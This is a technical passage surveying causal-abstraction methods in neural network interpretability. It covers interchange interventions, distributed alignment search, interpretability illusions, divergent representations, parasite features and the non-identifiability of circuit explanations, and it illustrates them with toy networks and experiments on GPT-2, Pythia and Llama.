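Philosophers have a much older version of this problem. Suppose a physical system implements a computation whenever we can match its states to the computation's states in the right order. A rock passes through a long series of slightly different physical states. If we label these states with the successive steps of a program, the rock would count as running the program under this definition. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used such triviality arguments against simple theories of implementation.

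David Chalmers replied that a computation's states have parts, and that a system implements the computation only if it has corresponding parts with the same causal relations between them. These relations must also hold for states that never occur. A list of labels for the rock's history doesn't specify what the rock would have done in a different state, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

Interchange interventions check this sort of causal relation, but they don't prevent the triviality. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider the new theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. In another respect it is much weaker, because it applies only to algorithms for the task that the network already solves. It doesn't imply that a rock or a network trained to play chess implements the equality circuit.

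### Admissible maps and new inputs

Geiger and colleagues considered allowing only "natural" maps, or relying on a separate theory of what internal states represent. They object that either would need a basis other than causation. If causal explanation is about control and what would happen if things were different, even a contrived map gives us all we need. So they accept that the network implements the algorithm, as they did for the D circuit, and restrict what counts as an explanation instead.

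They argue that researchers almost never want to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Researchers have seen a small sample of the network's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, and they may also want to know how it will change with further training. A task such as summarising a text also has no precise boundary. An explanation helps with any of this only if new inputs lead to the right values of the algorithm's variables. That is likely when the variables correspond to states that are native to the way the network works, and unlikely when they correspond to states that an elaborate map has constructed.

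The experiment with new names supports this view, because the map for the random model stopped working when the names changed. Geiger and colleagues also mention work by Jing Huang and others, who located causal variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would handle variants of a task. For instance, the task might be to say whether a price lies between two others, and a variant might give the prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The models tended to answer correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

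Contrived maps can be hard to learn, but this difficulty gives little protection against them in practice. Geiger and colleagues note that Sutter's team struggled to find such maps, and report that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn them. This is true of the equality algorithm that stores the first object. But for the other two equality algorithms, and for IOI even in random models, reversible networks learned maps that worked on unseen examples.

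Generalisation is a better criterion, but it comes in degrees. The IOI map for the random model generalised to new sentences but not to new names, so a researcher who had tested only new sentences would have accepted it. How far a map has to generalise depends on what the researcher means by the task. More than one map may also generalise. On the trained Pythia model, the non-linear map generalised perfectly to new names, but Sutter's team did not test a rival algorithm in the same way.

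### Are linear maps evidence or a stipulation?

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but allowing any map makes success meaningless, and there is no principled way to set a limit in between. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with its own consistency measure, which a sufficiently contrived map can still pass.

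Linear maps are a good first choice because each neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so later layers can use linearly encoded information in a single step. Neuroscientists use a similar heuristic when they look for linear relations between brain activity and a model's features. Linear maps can also fail, as they did on the random Pythia models, so a high score carries some information.

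The direct evidence for linear encoding is weaker than it looks, because the studies that found it assumed that any relevant structure would be linear and could hardly have found anything else. Geiger and colleagues cite such studies on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks, and knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Researchers who looked more widely have found exceptions in smaller networks. For example, recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude.

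Some apparent exceptions to linear encoding are less clear. For example, language models seem to represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate so that researchers can swap both of its coordinates at once. The encoding is a problem only if each variable is limited to one direction. The number of dimensions assigned to each variable can therefore matter as much as the choice between linear and non-linear maps.

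The match between linear IIA and the Pythia model's accuracy also hints at linear encoding. Sutter's team was inclined to take it as support but could not justify this formally. That interpretation assumes that a good method should find the algorithm only once the model can do the task, which is reasonable but doesn't show that the model uses this particular algorithm. IIA with linear maps was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

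A researcher who searches only for linear maps assumes from the start that the encoding is linear. A high score then supports the conditional claim that if the network encodes the variable linearly, it probably does so at the location tested. A low score doesn't show that the variable is absent. To support the assumption of linearity, the researcher has to show that the linear map predicts something it wasn't trained on, such as the model's answers for new names or currencies, and does so better than the alternatives.

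Even a perfect linear score can be misleading about what the network computes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can join directions that are unrelated in the network's normal operation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* gives an earlier example of a misleading score. In one of its experiments, a language model judged whether a sentence followed from another that differed by one word, and a rotation gave 100% IIA for a variable meaning "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". But the part of the network aligned with that variable held representations of the two words, not of the relation between them. The equality network also scored 100%, but there the team could not break the corresponding variables down into representations of the separate objects.

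## Can an intervention create the mechanism it seems to reveal?

Suppose a language model has to continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" or "are". At some layer, one coordinate of its internal state records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and nothing later in the model uses it. Another coordinate determines the verb, which is "are" if the coordinate is above 0 and "is" otherwise. Since "man" and "woman" are both singular, this second coordinate is −0.5 for both.

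Swapping either coordinate alone never changes the verb. But distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns what to swap, might learn the direction halfway between the two axes. A state's position along this direction is the sum of its coordinates divided by √2, so the "man" state (−1, −0.5) is at −1.5/√2 and the "woman" state (1, −0.5) is at 0.5/√2. Patching from "woman" into "man" moves the "man" state by the difference, √2, which adds 1 to each coordinate. The result is (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are", as if gender controlled the number of the verb.

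The example simplifies one from *Parasite Features*, in which Sutter and colleagues imagine adding an unused gender neuron to a model. An algorithm in which feminine subjects take "are" correctly predicts the output for three of the four combinations of base and source. It fails when both are "woman", because the swap then changes nothing and the model still produces "is". We can therefore detect the false match just by checking the model's ordinary behaviour, as we could for networks with random weights.

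### A dormant path in GPT-2

Researchers have argued about a similar effect since *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) called it an interpretability illusion. The paper's version combines a *disconnected* direction, which varies with the input but can't affect the output, with a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but stays constant on normal inputs. Patching along the sum of the two uses the variation in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

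Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching h₃ changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, although h₃ hasn't changed.

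Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a real model by returning to the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small. The S-Inhibition heads in that circuit steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name's position, so the model needs to represent whether that name came first or second. The layer 8 MLP lies between most of these heads, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. The team used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's neurons that seemed to carry the name's position, and another in the residual stream just after the MLP.

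The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. These dimensions form the null space of the output weights. The team measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average. They then repeated the patches without the part of each direction that lies in the null space.

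| What the team patched | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

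The direction in the MLP block owes most of its effect to a part that can't affect the output by itself. If we replace everything in the block, including that direction, the model becomes slightly *more* confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The comparison is not exact, because every part of the residual stream is connected to something that follows, so "disconnected" there means only that three Name Mover heads don't read it. But the learned direction in the residual stream also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

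The team also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones. I find this their most informative result, since random weights can't contain a learned mechanism for name positions. The result suggests that any MLP block between two communicating components will have such a direction.

A similar effect may explain why editing a fact often works even in layers that don't seem to store it. Researchers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, by changing the output weights of one MLP block. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov's team closely approximated these edits with interventions on a single direction. The interventions stopped working almost completely when the team removed the direction's disconnected part. An edit can legitimately create a new path, because its purpose is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the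 fact was stored in the edited layer.

### The dispute over the null space

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". A network's activations vary in certain directions as its inputs change, and the next weights ignore certain directions, which make up their null space. There is no reason for these two sets of directions to be at right angles, so a faithful representation will often lie partly in the null space, and removing that part can weaken its effect.

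Wu and colleagues apply the test to h₃ in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Because the output is 2h₂ + h₃, adding 2 to h₃ and subtracting 1 from h₂ leaves the output unchanged. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), therefore splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they use only the remainder to patch from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test thus removes 80% of the effect of a direction that is not an illusion.

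That figure depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. The remainder is shorter than the original direction, so patching along it has less effect. Makelov's team patches along directions of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to that length, the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes. (The reply's claim that rescaling would make the loss larger is wrong in this example.) But the illusory direction passes too, because the network has only one output and the remainder of every direction that affects it points the same way. Without rescaling, the test keeps 20% of the effect for h₃ and 40% for the illusory direction, so it doesn't distinguish them in this network either way. It is more likely to do so in GPT-2, where the output weights preserve 768 dimensions.

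Wu and colleagues also object that an IIA of 4.2% is a failed alignment. A patch can remove half of a preference without changing any answer, for example by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. In their own experiment, a direction in the residual stream reached an IIA of 70%, while one in the MLP block again reached only 4%. Makelov's team had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three components that each removed half of the preference would reliably change the answer. This is a fair defence of their measure, but the GPT-2 case is still only a partial illusion, and few researchers would have mistaken it for a complete explanation.

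The reply's criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and had no others to test it on. Such a direction supports at most the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer". The criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, where the test sentences had new names, objects and templates.

The deepest disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. We can describe the copying network's three units in rotated coordinates, so that its output is x − x + x. The illusory direction then carries the first copy of x, which the second normally cancels. Changing the first copy from 1 to 5 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the patch reveals a path that already existed. Makelov's team accepts that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary in the toy network. But in a transformer, the same change of coordinates would mix the activations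 of an MLP block with those of the residual stream, and the team thinks the boundaries between components are worth keeping. They also consider it unlikely that so many MLP blocks contain strong signals that cancel almost perfectly.

The same rotation works on the gender and verb example. We could say that gender affects the verb through two paths that always cancel. The model's outputs don't rule this out, but the description adds two mechanisms and predicts nothing new about how the model treats ordinary sentences. Wu and colleagues are right that a null space does not prove an illusion. But if every pair of cancelling paths counts as a discovery about the network's algorithm, the influence of gender on verb number also counts as one.

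The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues as a co-author of the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024). Its abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions.

### States outside the normal range

The patch in the gender example produces a gender coordinate of 0, a value that neither sentence produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues ask how often interventions produce such unnatural, or divergent, states, and when the divergence matters.

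Some divergence between altered and natural states is almost unavoidable. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from zero and so outside the disc. The only convex shapes that contain the result of every such swap are boxes whose sides line up with the axes. The team also found divergence in language models with three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. They measured it with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. In each case, the distance between altered and natural states exceeded the distance between two samples of natural states.

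Divergence is harmless if the rest of the network doesn't respond to it. For example, a change in the null space is harmless, and so is moving a variable from 2 to 5 when later layers use only its sign, even if 5 never occurs in that context. But whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made, because a change that cancels out over a whole layer can still mislead someone studying the individual weights in that layer.

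Harmful divergence activates parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant's team gives an example with four inputs and three ReLU units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5), u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers "A" if u₁, u₂ or u₃ is above zero, and "B" otherwise. Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u₁ and u₂ respectively. Class B's natural states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate none of the three, so no natural state activates u₃.

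A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs "A". But only u₃ is active, so the intervention produces this output through a unit that plays no part in recognising class A.

An altered state can also behave normally in the contexts tested and fail in others. The team adds a third answer, C, and a separate context signal to the network. With the altered state above, the answer switches from A to C once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas with natural states it switches only above 1.25. A researcher who tests the patch only with weak signals would miss the difference.

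### Keeping patched states realistic

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to train the alignment map to produce realistic states. For each swap, they collect natural states with the variable values that the patched state is supposed to have, and average them to get a target c. They then add a penalty to the usual DAS loss:

penalty = ½‖h* − c‖² − ½cos(h*, c),

where h* is the patched state. The penalty falls as h* gets closer to the target and points in a more similar direction. A separate weight sets how much it counts.

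On a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights on the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. The team then tried a variant of the penalty on artificial data with ten classes, applying it only to the dimensions the map treats as causal. Replacing the DAS loss with this variant cut the earth mover's distance along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases. Maps trained with the penalty also worked better on classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in how well the maps transferred.

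This usefully links realism to generalisation, but the evidence comes from a small artificial task. The team also warns that a silent path can still be active after divergence is reduced, and that it has no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. The target itself can be unrealistic, because an average of natural states may not be a natural state. In the three-unit network, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates nothing and makes the network answer "B".

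### Reading one direction and writing another

An intervention can also connect two unrelated directions without producing an unnatural state. *Parasite Features* (Sutter et al.) gives general conditions for this, using two kinds of direction, both unit vectors. A direction d is *discriminative* if d · h is above some threshold a for every state h in one class of inputs and below −a for every state in the other. A direction s is *steering* if the network gives one answer whenever s · h is above a threshold b and another whenever it is below −b. In the example of gender and verbs, d is the gender coordinate and s is the verb coordinate.

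Swapping one recoded value under a linear alignment map always has the form

h* = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w.

The map reads the difference between source and base along r and writes it along w. A rotation must read and write along the same direction. Other reversible linear maps only need r · w = 1, so they can read along d and write along a mixture of d and s, with any amount of s.

Let k be the distance that the state moves along s for each unit of difference along d. The swap works for every base and source if

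(m + b) / 2a < k < g / e.

Here m is the largest distance of any state from zero along s, g is the smallest distance between any state and a steering threshold, and e is the largest difference along d between two states of the same class. The left side makes k large enough for a swap between classes to push any state past the threshold, while the right side keeps k small enough that a swap within a class does not. The theorem requires a steering direction, a discriminative direction that is not parallel to it, and enough separation between the classes for such a k to exist. The two directions can be orthogonal and unrelated to each other.

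With k = 0.5 in the gender example, a map can read along (1, 0) and write along (1, 0.5). Patching from "woman" into "man" now moves the state from (−1, −0.5) to (1, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". We would expect the same state for "The women next to the counter", so checking whether the state ever occurs naturally in the model wouldn't reveal the problem. The penalty from Grant's team might, because its target would be the average state for "woman", (1, −0.5), which produces "is".

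Rotations can find such features too, but only if the classes are further apart. If the gender coordinate were −0.2 for "man" and 0.2 for "woman", a rotation could add at most 0.2 to the verb coordinate, leaving it at −0.3. A linear map with k = 2.5 would still raise it to 0.5.

Besides the three conditions, the proof requires the network to give the algorithm's answers when nothing is swapped. Otherwise, a swap between identical inputs refutes the algorithm whatever map is used, as happens when both inputs are "woman". So the theorem is most worrying for algorithms that correctly describe the network's behaviour.

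A faithful feature can also meet these conditions, so Sutter and colleagues call a feature a parasite only if its two directions are causally independent in the network. They admit that this is hard to define, but consider either of two signs sufficient: the two directions concern unrelated properties of the training data, or moving along d doesn't change where the thresholds lie along s. Unlike Makelov's disconnected direction, d may have a real use elsewhere, such as choosing between "he" and "she", so the objection that null spaces are harmless doesn't apply.

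### A nonsense rule in Pythia

To test whether DAS finds parasites in practice, the team proposed a rule that no competent language model would follow: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Every subject in the data was singular. They used Pythia-1b. Their map rotated the whole state and then applied a reversible linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates, one of which they swapped. The full map is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on another 50.

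Swaps using the more flexible map strongly shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs in many layers, while rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap changed the odds about 17-fold with the flexible map and 8-fold with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as the flexible map, at about 12-fold, so allowing only rotations does not remove the risk. All of these swaps were in the residual stream, where Makelov's team had recommended looking to avoid illusions.

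A second nonsense rule made the topic of a review determine its sentiment. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into the same sentence about a concert made the model more likely to call the review negative. On nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data, such swaps multiplied the odds of the intended label over the other by about 37. Testing on new words exposed the false alignment in randomly initialised models, but it doesn't expose this one. The directions for food and for sentiment are real and apply to new words, and the map adds only the connection between them.

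### The carried digit in Llama

Neither of those rules was plausible, but for addition, Sutter's team tested a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, they add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A recent interpretability benchmark includes the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B does something similar, with an internal variable for whether to carry. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

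The model solves over 99% of these additions, but rotations had failed to find the variable. A slightly more flexible map found it with high accuracy, most clearly in layer 20. One could have read this as a success for richer alignment maps. Carrying really does affect the tens digit, so we can't dismiss the connection as nonsense, as we could with gender and verbs, and we need evidence from inside the network.

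The team trained new maps for the same layer so that removing the carry would lower the answer by n, a number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. With n = 3, for example, the swap should turn 91 into 88. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 3, but the maps were at least 96.6% accurate for every such n. The high accuracy for n = 10 is therefore very weak evidence of how the model adds. It does show that the state contains information about carrying and that some direction shifts the answer by 10.

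The team also moved a randomly chosen prompt to each point of a grid over the two coordinates that the linear part of the map can mix, and recorded how its answer changed. Prompts with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal. The answer stayed the same around both clusters, and rose or fell by 10 only in regions away from them, along the other diagonal. The results for the nonsense verb rule were similar.

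For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, where singular subjects take "is" and plural subjects take "are". This time, singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts lay in the region that produces plural verbs. The same direction could both separate the prompts and change the output.

Sutter and colleagues treat the right angle between the two directions in the spurious cases as somewhat informative. The angle alone is weak evidence, because a linear map can stretch the plane and change it. The positions of the clusters are more informative. If a prompt with a carry keeps its answer when both of its coordinates move to where prompts without a carry normally lie, those coordinates are not acting as the carry variable. The answer changes only when one coordinate is swapped without the other. In the first example,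 too, copying both the gender and verb coordinates from "woman" into "man" gives (1, −0.5), and the verb stays "is". In GPT-2, replacing the whole MLP block likewise removed the effect that a single direction had produced.

Finally, the team removed both coordinates from the model's state in layer 20. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions instead left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is slightly larger than for random directions but still tiny. If the digits are random, 45% of additions need a carry, so a model that could no longer tell when to carry, and never did, would get only 55% right.

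This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on these two coordinates alone, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use them, because networks can compensate for missing parts, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do. Another copy of the carry might take over, or later layers might recompute it from the digits. A second copy could also explain why moving a prompt between the clusters has no effect. Llama may even have a carry variable that is encoded non-linearly, which this kind of map couldn't isolate.

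## Can incompatible explanations pass the same test?

The experiments on Llama are consistent with several explanations of how it does addition, and further experiments could rule some of them out. The problem is worse if two contradictory explanations both pass every test that researchers regard as sufficient. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for each of its unknown parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation meets the standard that researchers have set for accepting one. When more than one explanation meets it, repeating the same test on more data doesn't help, because they all pass again.

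### Two algorithms for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One algorithm for it checks "A or B" and "not both", and answers "true" if both checks succeed. Another checks "A without B" and "B without A", and answers "true" if either succeeds.

| A, B | "A or B" | "Not both" | "A without B" | "B without A" | Answer of either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
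| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intermediate values of the first algorithm distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1) but not (0, 1) from (1, 0). The reverse is true of the second algorithm, so no relabelling turns one algorithm into the other. Interventions also affect them differently. Take (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the first algorithm, replacing the value of "A or B" with its value from the source changes the answer to 1, because "not both" is still 1. In the second algorithm, both intermediate variables are 0 on both inputs, so replacing their values has no effect.

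Yet one network can implement both. Suppose its first hidden layer computes

n = ReLU(1 − A − B), m = ReLU(A + B − 1), a = ReLU(A),

its second hidden layer computes

p = ReLU(a − n − m), q = ReLU(1 − a − n − m),

and it answers "true" if p + q is above zero. Here n is 1 only when neither input is true, and m is 1 only when both are. They hold the first algorithm's variables with 0 and 1 reversed, while p and q hold the second algorithm's variables.

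If we copy n from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0), n drops to 0, q rises to 1 and the network outputs "true", as the first algorithm predicts. If we copy p or q instead, nothing changes, as the second predicts. Every other swap also matches the predictions, because the network outputs "true" exactly when n and m are both 0, whatever a is, which is also exactly when p or q is above 0. Both algorithms therefore have an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

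In this network the algorithms describe successive stages of the computation, so they conflict only if someone presents one as the network's whole method. Méloux and colleagues use a broader definition, counting two explanations as incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but name different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

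### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation and count how many pass the usual tests. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and learned XOR from inputs of 0 and 1 with a little random noise added. They examined it with two strategies that together cover most work in mechanistic interpretability.

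The first strategy, *where-then-what*, is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. The team ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron, layer by layer, and kept the assignments that were consistent with the activations.

More than one gate often fits the same neuron. For example, a neuron that holds A + B has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. If we count everything above 0 as true, the neuron computes "A or B", but if we count only the 2 as true, it computes "A and B". The search drops a reading if it leaves no gate that fits a later neuron. Even so, the circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

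The second strategy, *what-then-where*, starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. The team tried to match the intermediate variables of the two XOR algorithms above to every possible set of neurons, and measured the IIA of each mapping. After leaving out mappings that a more inclusive one already covered, they had 159 with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

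These totals overstate the number of distinct theories. If a network computes "A or B" in one layer and passes it unchanged to the next, an algorithm with that variable fits in two places, and each place counts as a separate explanation. Many of the interpretations of a circuit may likewise differ in only one gate. The more significant result is that both algorithms passed, because they disagree about what the network computes on the way to its answer.

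### Larger networks and more tasks

In further experiments, the team trained many networks on various two-input gates and varied the width of the hidden layers. As the width grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. But they are underestimates, because the team tested only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network and interpreted only the sparser of these.

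By contrast, training on several tasks reduced the number of explanations. In networks with three neurons per layer, the number fell as the team raised the number of gates a network had to compute at once from one to four, and did not change significantly beyond four. The team had expected a fall because a network that has to do more with the same neurons should use them more efficiently.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) looks for conditions that produce a unique circuit, also in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Simplifying the task reduced the networks to a single causal pathway but increased the number of redundant circuits. Both can happen because many overlapping circuits can contain the same pathway along with different amounts of unneeded material. Training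 methods that encourage sparse networks, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by two layers of 128 neurons and three layers of three neurons each. The team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last part of the network, from the first three-neuron layer to the output. Any of these can complete any valid circuit in the earlier part, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if the earlier part has at least one. The team leaves open whether it does, but by their own definition the entire earlier part is a valid circuit. The example shows that realistic inputs don't remove the ambiguity, but it provides little evidence about the effect of size, because all the redundancy the team counted is in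 a section about as small as the XOR networks.

A single counterexample, even in a toy network, refutes the claim that a perfect score guarantees a unique explanation. We can't infer from toy networks how often uniqueness fails in language models. Language models are far larger, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also perform far more tasks, which should reduce it. XOR has only four inputs, ignoring the noise, so two algorithms can differ on at most sixteen pairs of base and source inputs. A language task can always be tested on new sentences, any of which could rule out a candidate explanation.

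Researchers can't list all the explanations of a large model. They usually stop when they find one that works, so they don't learn how many others would also work. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would. That seems fair, especially since repeated circuit searches in Pythia gave such different results on fresh samples of words.

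### Simplicity and stricter tests

If we choose the simplest explanation that passes, our choice for XOR depends on which operations we treat as basic. If "not both" and "A without B" count as single gates, both algorithms need three gates. If we allow only "and", "or" and "not", the first needs four and the second needs five. Even if we agree on how to count, it isn't obvious why one extra gate should rule out an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. To justify preferring simpler explanations, we would need evidence that training tends to produce mechanisms that are simple by the same measure.

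Another reply is that IIA is too weak a test because it compares only outputs. Méloux and colleagues hope that full causal abstraction will help, because they take it to require an account of all the network's states. But constructive abstraction allows some of the network's variables to be left out. In the network with n, m, a, p and q, both algorithms are constructive abstractions. The first leaves out a, p and q, and the second leaves out n, m and a.

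We could require an explanation to account for every part of the network. Both algorithms would then fail, and only a longer algorithm that includes all five hidden variables would pass. That answer is unique, but it just describes the whole network. In a language model, the same rule would bring back the billions of numbers that the explanation was supposed to replace. A more moderate rule would require evidence that the omitted parts don't matter for the behaviour in question.

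A third proposal, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper compares this result to the plausible explanations that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce for networks with random weights.

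A comparison with random networks would guard against lucky matches, which are a danger when a researcher tries thousands of mappings. But luck isn't why both XOR algorithms score 100%. The comparison could show that each score is better than chance without giving any reason to prefer one algorithm. To choose between them, researchers need an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, and in the five-neuron network no swap of either algorithm's own variables provides one.

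### When two explanations count as one

Some explanations that pass may be the same explanation in different forms, in which case we don't need to choose between them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two XOR algorithms are different. If a network's only hidden units hold "A without B" and "B without A", its hidden layer implements the second algorithm but not the first, because the layer is in the same state for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the first algorithm requires different states for them.

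Sun and Toneva use the principle to test whether two *networks* work in the same way, even if nobody knows what that way is. They first make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, on the assumption that such changes leave the interpretation intact. They then compare internal states, counting two networks as close if a linear transformation can turn the states of each into those of the other. In each of n rounds, they check whether the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network, and make the same check for the second network. If s is the total number of times the answer is yes, the score is

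congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks work differently, each should always be closer to its own variants, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If they work the same way, each answer should be yes about half the time, so s/n is 1 and the score is 1. The score would also be 1 if one answer were always yes and the other always no. This could happen if one network's variants lay close together in the middle of the other's widely scattered variants, so the two counts are worth looking at separately.

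The team calibrated the method on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-wrote six transformers that solve it, four by sorting the list and two by counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score therefore seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are.

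Earlier circuit studies concluded that two sizes of GPT-2 share one circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) and that Pythia models share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. If the method is reliable, researchers could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B.

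The team also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across words of all kinds, and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar. The 0.48 is hard to interpret because it is higher than the average between two sorting algorithms, even though the two GPT-2 tasks are quite different. This suggests that scores from different experiments are not on a common scale.

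Sun and Toneva also prove that, under the conditions of their framework, two networks have equivalent interpretations if and only if their representations are similar. This doesn't establish which interpretation is right. If one of two equivalent networks has several acceptable explanations, they presumably all apply to the other as well. Using the method also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and that depends on a circuit search whose result may not be unique.

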